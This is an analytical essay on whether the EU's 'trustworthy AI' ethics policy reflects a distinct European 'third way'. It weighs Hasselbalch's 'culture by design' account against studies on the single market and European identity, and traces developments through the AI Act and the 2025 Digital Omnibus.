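Stamboliev and Christiaens's reading conflicts with Hasselbalch's account of the title as a conclusion the group reached together, and with the fairly exact meaning she and Søe gave the word. If they are right, members could agree on the word because nobody had to accept a definition. Hasselbalch could answer that a term with seven requirements and a list of questions is not very empty. She could also point out that she, too, describes values as something interest groups negotiate, though she says little about who gave way.

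### How much does the single market explain?

Troels Krarup and Maja Horst worked with far more material in *European artificial intelligence policy as digital single market making* (2023). Like Stamboliev and Christiaens, they do not cite Hasselbalch. They searched the EU's online repository of legal and policy documents for everything that mentioned AI between 1977 and 2021, and found some 1,500 documents. There were on average 3.3 a year up to 2014, and 529 in 2021. "Artificial intelligence" appeared alongside "single market" markedly more often than alongside "ethics". Krarup and Horst then read 27 documents from 2015 to 2021 closely, including both of the expert group's reports, and looked for tensions and contradictions in the policy.

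They conclude that EU policy on AI is built around single-market integration, meaning the removal of barriers to trade and competition between member states. In the documents they read, the Commission treats ethics and market integration as supporting each other. It argues that strong data protection creates trust, that a data economy cannot reach its potential without trust, and that common rules save companies from a patchwork of national ones. The law also supports their conclusion. Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market, and the Commission used it as a legal basis for all five of the digital bills they examined, including its proposal for an AI Act.

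Krarup and Horst's account explains much that Hasselbalch leaves unexplained, such as why the Commission took up AI ethics when member states could have done so, and why it connected values so readily with products and companies. It also better explains the shared data infrastructure, which she sees as a defence of European values against foreign providers. Krarup and Horst describe an older problem of market policy, in which a company collects data to compete, the data become something every competitor needs, and the Commission wants the data opened up so that competition can continue.

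Their evidence also has weak points. They don't report how often "single market" appears in EU documents unrelated to AI, and the phrase is bound to be common in a repository of EU law. A bill's legal basis shows which power the Commission could use, but not necessarily why it proposed the bill. Officials who cared only about protecting people from biased software might still have had to present their bill as an internal market measure.

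Hasselbalch could accept nearly all of this, because she includes the idea of ethics as a competitive advantage among the ways the policy handled conflicts of interest. But her best reply would be that the single market explains why Europe wanted one set of rules, but not what they contain. A uniform rule that required nothing of developers would have removed barriers between member states just as well as one that required human oversight.

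### Is culture a cause or a name for the result?

The study closest to Hasselbalch's thesis, *Artificial intelligence and European identity* (Von Essen and Ossewaarde, 2023), supports only half of it. The study examined how the Commission presented its AI programme as European, coding nine strategy papers, 71 speeches and 67 press releases from April 2018 to May 2021 for references to European history, values and purposes.

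The Commission appealed to a European identity, much as Hasselbalch says, to urge member states to act together. But it repeated "trustworthy" and "human-centric" without connecting them to specific European values. It relied more on goals, such as prosperity and better cancer diagnosis, and on pride in Europe's technological history, which is also a cultural claim but hardly the one Hasselbalch has in mind. Commissioner Mariya Gabriel, for example, said in 2018 that industrial revolutions had spread from Europe to the rest of the world.

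*Artificial intelligence and European identity* is better evidence of how the Commission promoted the policy than of how the experts wrote it. Von Essen and Ossewaarde coded speeches and press releases, where one would expect slogans, and the Commission papers they coded did not include the expert group's derivation of requirements from fundamental rights. They also think the Commission was trying to win over a sceptical public, while Hasselbalch is interested in its influence on the people who build AI.

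In *Digital Sovereignty and the EU's Identity Between Technological Innovation and European Values*, Coletti, Ducci and Moro (2025) connect the debate on European identity with the "tech war" between the United States and China. The EU may have been working out its identity by competing over AI. If so, that identity can't simply have existed beforehand and driven the policy.

Hasselbalch uses "culture" in two senses, which makes it hard to settle what caused the policy. Following Hughes, she describes the culture of a technological system as the sum of the interests at work in it. Culture in this sense already includes industry and the single market, so it cannot be an alternative explanation to them. But she also calls culture "a force external to the very system", and such a force could be a cause. For example, a member who wanted privacy among the requirements could point to binding law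 that was older than the AI strategy, and a company would have found it hard to object.

In most of what she describes, then, "culture" seems to be a name for the outcome rather than a cause of it. The exception is this inherited body of law, which probably limited what the group could write. It might also explain why privacy became one of the seven requirements while the red lines disappeared, since members may have found it easier to defend a value already backed by law. Comparing the group's successive drafts with each member's comments could test this. Without that comparison, the red lines remain the clearest known case of industry openly resisting a proposed ethical limit, and industry succeeded in keeping them out of the ethics guidelines.

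## Was Europe's "third way" distinct, and has it lasted?

Hasselbalch makes three claims about Europe's "third way" without separating them. She documents that EU institutions described their AI policy as different from US and Chinese policy, and she mostly assumes that it was. By the end of the article she recommends how to carry out the third way, so she also thinks Europe ought to pursue it.

### Who called it a "third way"?

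Hasselbalch describes an agenda "from the outset explicitly framed as a European 'third way'", but she quotes no EU document that uses the phrase. "From the outset" also fits badly with the rest of her account, in which the first strategy mentioned values only briefly, as a "concern", and trustworthy AI became the third way through the expert group's work. In a February 2020 post on DataEthics.eu, she wrote that people had "dubbed" the approach a third way, which sounds more like a commentator's label than an official one.

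Reiners and Kachelmann (2025), in *The EU digital strategy between sovereignty and green transformation*, examined EU strategy papers, Council conclusions and laws from 2015 to early 2025. They conclude that the EU presents itself as a "third way" between an American model of market freedom and a Chinese model of state surveillance. They too cite official texts for this idea without quoting the phrase from them there, though an EU text that contains it may well exist. The closest official wording in Hasselbalch's post is von der Leyen's 2019 remark that "we have to find our European way", balancing the wide use of data with privacy, safety and ethical standards.

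In a survey of early EU policy, Stix (2021) quotes the coordinated plan's ambition to make Europe the "world-leading region" for "cutting-edge, ethical and secure AI". Stix concludes that this focus on ethical AI "could" distinguish the EU from the United States and China, a more cautious claim than Hasselbalch's.

### Different from what?

Hasselbalch gives one example from each of Europe's two rivals, biased sentencing software in American courts and China's social credit system. She contrasts these uses of technology with what European policymakers hoped to achieve, but analyses no American or Chinese policy document. The difference is smaller if European practice is compared with American and Chinese practice. In the same passage, she reports that EU member states were trying out AI for predictive policing, tracing vulnerable children and even social scoring.

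*Embedding artificial intelligence in society* (Borsci, Lehtola and colleagues, 2022) briefly compares the Commission's 2020 White Paper with a 2019 document from the US National Science and Technology Council and a 2017 one from China's State Council. According to the paper, the American and Chinese governments both see AI mainly as a source of economic gain, and trust as a technical quality of the product, while the Commission also wants citizens to trust the people who make and govern AI. This comparison supports Hasselbalch, but it probably overstates the difference. The American council's 2019 research plan made ethical, legal and societal implications one of its eight strategies, and China's 2017 plan called for laws and ethical norms on AI.

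According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The EU needs a clear pitch for its human-centric approach*, European policymakers struggle to explain how "human-centric" differs from the "people-centred" development that China champions. It proposes showing that the European version includes civil and political rights as well as economic and social development. That would be a real difference, but it comes more from Europe's existing rights law than from anything the expert group wrote about design.

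The AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) are a bigger problem for Hasselbalch's thesis. In 2019, 42 countries, including the United States, adopted the OECD's recommendation on trustworthy AI. She places this "a few months" after the EU's ethics guidelines, but the gap was only about six weeks. The OECD's drafters could have borrowed from the expert group's December draft, but governments well beyond Europe still endorsed "trustworthy AI" almost as soon as the EU had finished defining it.

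Hasselbalch answers that the guidelines stood out because they dealt with how people build AI and were more practical than codes of principles. That is true of the two texts, but a recommendation to governments will usually be more general than a guide for developers. It would be fairer to compare the guidelines with other advice to developers, some of which was American. Value sensitive design, which her framework draws on, began in the United States. The IEEE, whose standard for AI assistants she helped write, is an engineering association based there. Building values into design was therefore not a specifically European idea. It was more unusual for a public authority with the power to propose laws to endorse such a detailed list.

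The most recent comparison points the same way. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for national AI strategies around the world and found them in 95 countries. They coded 74 national strategies available in English, along with those of the EU, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region, recording which goals, approaches and principles each one contained:

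| Element | National strategies that include it (of 74) |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Focus on legislation and regulation | fewer than 30 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |

A government that promises ethical AI and global leadership is therefore doing what most others do. Rights and regulation are much less common, so Europe has a stronger claim to be different on those subjects. The study's coding is crude because it counts a passing mention as much as a whole chapter, and the study was not designed to compare the EU with the United States and China.

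Faveri and Bhasin also found differences within Europe. Member states largely share the Commission's economic and regulatory aims but pay less attention to diversity and inclusion. They mention human rights as a goal more often than the Commission does, which weakens the case for treating the Commission as the guardian of European values. However, the comparison seems to use the Commission's 2025 action plan, while many of the national strategies are older. The gap may therefore reflect a change in the Commission's priorities more than a long-standing disagreement.

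### Compliance without investment

Hasselbalch was disappointed early on. On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a five-year digital plan, a data strategy and the White Paper on AI. In her post on DataEthics.eu, she welcomed the White Paper's use of the seven requirements, but objected that the values had become mostly a matter of risk and legal compliance. Beyond that, she found only three concrete plans for trustworthy AI: turning the assessment list into a training kit, promoting responsible data management and promoting ethical principles abroad.

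The data strategy was far more ambitious about getting Europeans to use AI in general. It covered European cloud services, pooled data, public procurement and shared "data spaces" for sectors such as health and farming. On values, she found little more than a stronger right for individuals to move their data between services and rules for intermediaries that handle data on people's behalf.

She feared that Europe would repeat a mistake it had made with privacy, when it left users to manage their own rights after others had already built the systems. Computer science students did not consider ethics, she wrote, and many of the necessary methods were still experimental. In the post and in the conclusion of her article, she asked for investment or other public support for:

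- features that keep a human involved in automated decisions, and better methods for anonymising data and collecting less of it
- ways to assess social and ethical effects, and tools for detecting bias in government decisions
- a network of universities and research institutes working on trustworthy AI
- legal and ethical data-sharing projects, and public purchasing that favours trustworthy AI over just any AI
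- "redress by design", meaning systems built so that people can contest a decision and have it put right

Several of these came from the expert group's policy recommendations, so she was partly asking the Commission to take advice she had helped write. She also assumed that spending would produce a new design culture.

Borsci and colleagues explain why Europe's "third way" might not last. They use the "culture cycle", a model in which cultural change depends on ideas, institutions, everyday practices and individuals. The Commission had ideas (European values) and institutions (laws and guidelines), but it offered little on everyday practices, such as how a team should design and test a system. The expert group had itself acknowledged that traditional testing is not enough for AI. Borsci and colleagues think the plan left the market to work out the rest, and warn that without better measures,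 developers may look for shortcuts through the assessment list instead of testing their systems rigorously. They also cite a survey of 1,215 people with a stake in European AI, in which 95 percent were unsure whether it was possible to ensure trustworthiness.

This supports Hasselbalch's view that compliance is not enough, but it weakens her case for the assessment list, which she considered the most concrete expression of the new culture. A team can agree that fairness matters and still not know which test to run. The problem has lasted. *Is AI made in Europe automatically responsible AI?* (2026), from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, observes that debates on digital sovereignty often remain vague about how to embed "European values" in technology.

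### From the AI Act to the Digital Omnibus

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. As Reiners and Kachelmann describe it, the law bans some uses, sets strict duties for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and policing, and requires labels or disclosure for chatbots and generated images. The bans cover social scoring and, with exceptions, live biometric identification. If the rule that chatbots must disclose what they are is counted, the Act includes some form of three of the four "red lines" that Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed. It does not include the fourth, on autonomous weapons, because it excludes military systems.

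In 2020 Hasselbalch predicted that the third way might settle into a framework of risk-based requirements, and it did. It is less clear whether this was the loss she feared. Makers of high-risk systems have to address training data, human oversight and documentation before they sell a product, so the law affects how those systems are designed. Pavlidis, in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, argues that fundamental rights act as "legal thresholds and procedural triggers" throughout a system's life, and are more than aspirations. Compliance is also what most clearly distinguishes Europe's approach. Dozens of governments had endorsed trustworthy AI, but O'Beara (2025) points out in *The European Union's Human-Centric Approach to AI* that the EU was the first to adopt a binding AI law that applies across sectors.

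That difference soon came under pressure. By May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) was describing a "pivot" from regulation towards innovation, and warning that the EU could lose its standing as a regulatory power if it deregulated. Reiners and Kachelmann see a gradual change from 2023, as semiconductor shortages and slow growth made competitiveness more urgent.

The European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (November 2025) promised a shift "from rules to results". It came with the Digital Omnibus, a set of proposed amendments to EU digital law. These would confirm that companies can rely on their "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, clarify when data stripped of direct identifiers no longer count as personal, and postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to 16 months. They would also make obligations for data intermediaries "clearer, lighter and voluntary".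 Hasselbalch had counted rules for intermediaries among the measures in the 2020 data strategy that served values, which she found too few, and the Commission was now proposing to loosen those rules.

The European Commission presented the proposals, which needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, as a simplification that would safeguard core principles. Critics saw a larger change. *European AI FOMO* (Bieker and Nolan, 2026) describes a retreat from global rule-setting and fundamental rights, driven by a "fear of missing out". Paul Nemitz, a lawyer who spent much of his career at the Commission, had hoped that 2025 would consolidate what he calls Europe's "civilisational choice" to put democracy and law above technology and business models, but his *EU digital policy in 2025* (2026) describes a "loss of orientation". *The Transition to a New Digital Policy Agenda*,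 from the Irish policy institute IIEA, is milder. It describes a Commission that is cutting regulatory burdens but may still propose new laws, such as a Digital Fairness Act.

The data strategy contains some of what Hasselbalch had asked for. The European Commission planned "data labs" to help companies anonymise data, generate artificial datasets and train models without moving the original data. It also promised research funding for artificial data. In 2020 Hasselbalch had wanted better anonymisation so that people would keep more control, whereas the Commission's main aim in 2025 was to release more data for AI. Anonymisation can serve both purposes, but under the strategy, "data holders" decide about sharing, and they will often be companies or public bodies rather than the people the data describe.

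The strategy's other plans were mostly about general capacity. The European Commission had invested €336 million in 14 data spaces between 2021 and 2024, and expected the EU to invest around €100 million in expanding them from 2026. It also wanted "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, and announced a law to speed up the building of data centres and reduce reliance on infrastructure elsewhere in the world.

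This supports Hasselbalch's complaint that ethics would come second to AI uptake. It less clearly betrays the third way as she described it, because the infrastructure she praised was also meant to reduce dependence on foreign providers. Europeans may need their own computing centres to apply their own rules with confidence. But owning a computing centre does nothing to make the systems trained there fair, and she had asked for a separate budget for that.

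### A European model for everyone?

Hasselbalch later promoted the European approach abroad. In October 2024 she and Carolina Aguerre published DataEthics.eu's *The EU Human-Centric Approach to AI*, which proposes that approach as a foundation for a global framework. They had noticed that governments and organisations around the world now called their principles human-centric without an agreed definition. The work grew out of a report for an EU project funded by the Commission's Service for Foreign Policy Instruments, which pays for foreign policy activities, so Hasselbalch was again helping to develop a policy she also studied.

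Aguerre and Hasselbalch include the AI Act in their definition, along with the seven requirements, the Charter and the history of European data policy. They call the approach a "distinctive feature" of the EU but also propose it for general use. These positions are compatible if "European" refers to where the approach developed or how thoroughly Europe has put it into law, but not if it means values that only Europeans hold. Borsci and colleagues connect the Commission's emphasis on rights with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which suggests that much of the content was never exclusively European.

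The commercial argument is harder to reconcile with the aim of making the EU's approach a global model. If trustworthy AI gives European companies a competitive advantage, that advantage shrinks as the EU persuades other countries to adopt the same standards. European companies might still keep a head start because they had to adapt first.

A global version of Europe's approach may also lose some of its content. In 2020 Hasselbalch took "human-centric" to mean that the individual's interests prevail over other interests in society. In the DataEthics.eu text of 2024, it also means steering AI to benefit "humanity as a whole, and not the few". More governments could accept that, including some that are willing to override an individual's interests for the general good. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, faced a similar choice with its Framework Convention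 on AI. The treaty covers the design and development of AI as well as its use, which is close to what Hasselbalch wanted. But GPPi (2026), a Berlin think tank, explains that the negotiators chose broad principles partly because detailed rules might have put off potential signatories.

Evidence that others have followed Europe must be read carefully too. Reiners and Kachelmann write that an EU declaration on digital rights influenced an OECD declaration of 2022, but they date the EU declaration to 2023, so any influence must have come from earlier drafts. Borsci and colleagues give a better example, a Chinese law on personal information that resembled the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in many respects, including limits on the data companies collect. They also note that China uses AI to monitor and control its citizens. A government can evidently borrow European rules for companies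 without accepting the European view of what the state owes the individual.

Europe is also influenced from outside. In *An EU Digital Infrastructure Narrative*, which she published for DataEthics.eu in June 2025, Hasselbalch wrote that opponents had begun to challenge the AI Act within months of its adoption. Her example was the code of practice for general-purpose AI, the large models behind services such as ChatGPT. Citing two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, she reported pressure from American technology companies. The US mission to the EU had also urged the Commission and several member states to oppose the code as it stood.

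"Culture by design" (2020) described foreign technology mainly as the threat that led Europe to state its values. In the 2025 DataEthics.eu post, Hasselbalch says that outside pressure, security and alliances have always shaped how the EU carries out its digital policy, and she expects this to continue. This account is more political and leaves less room for Europe to choose its own course. However, she doesn't show that the lobbying changed the code, which was still in draft when she wrote.
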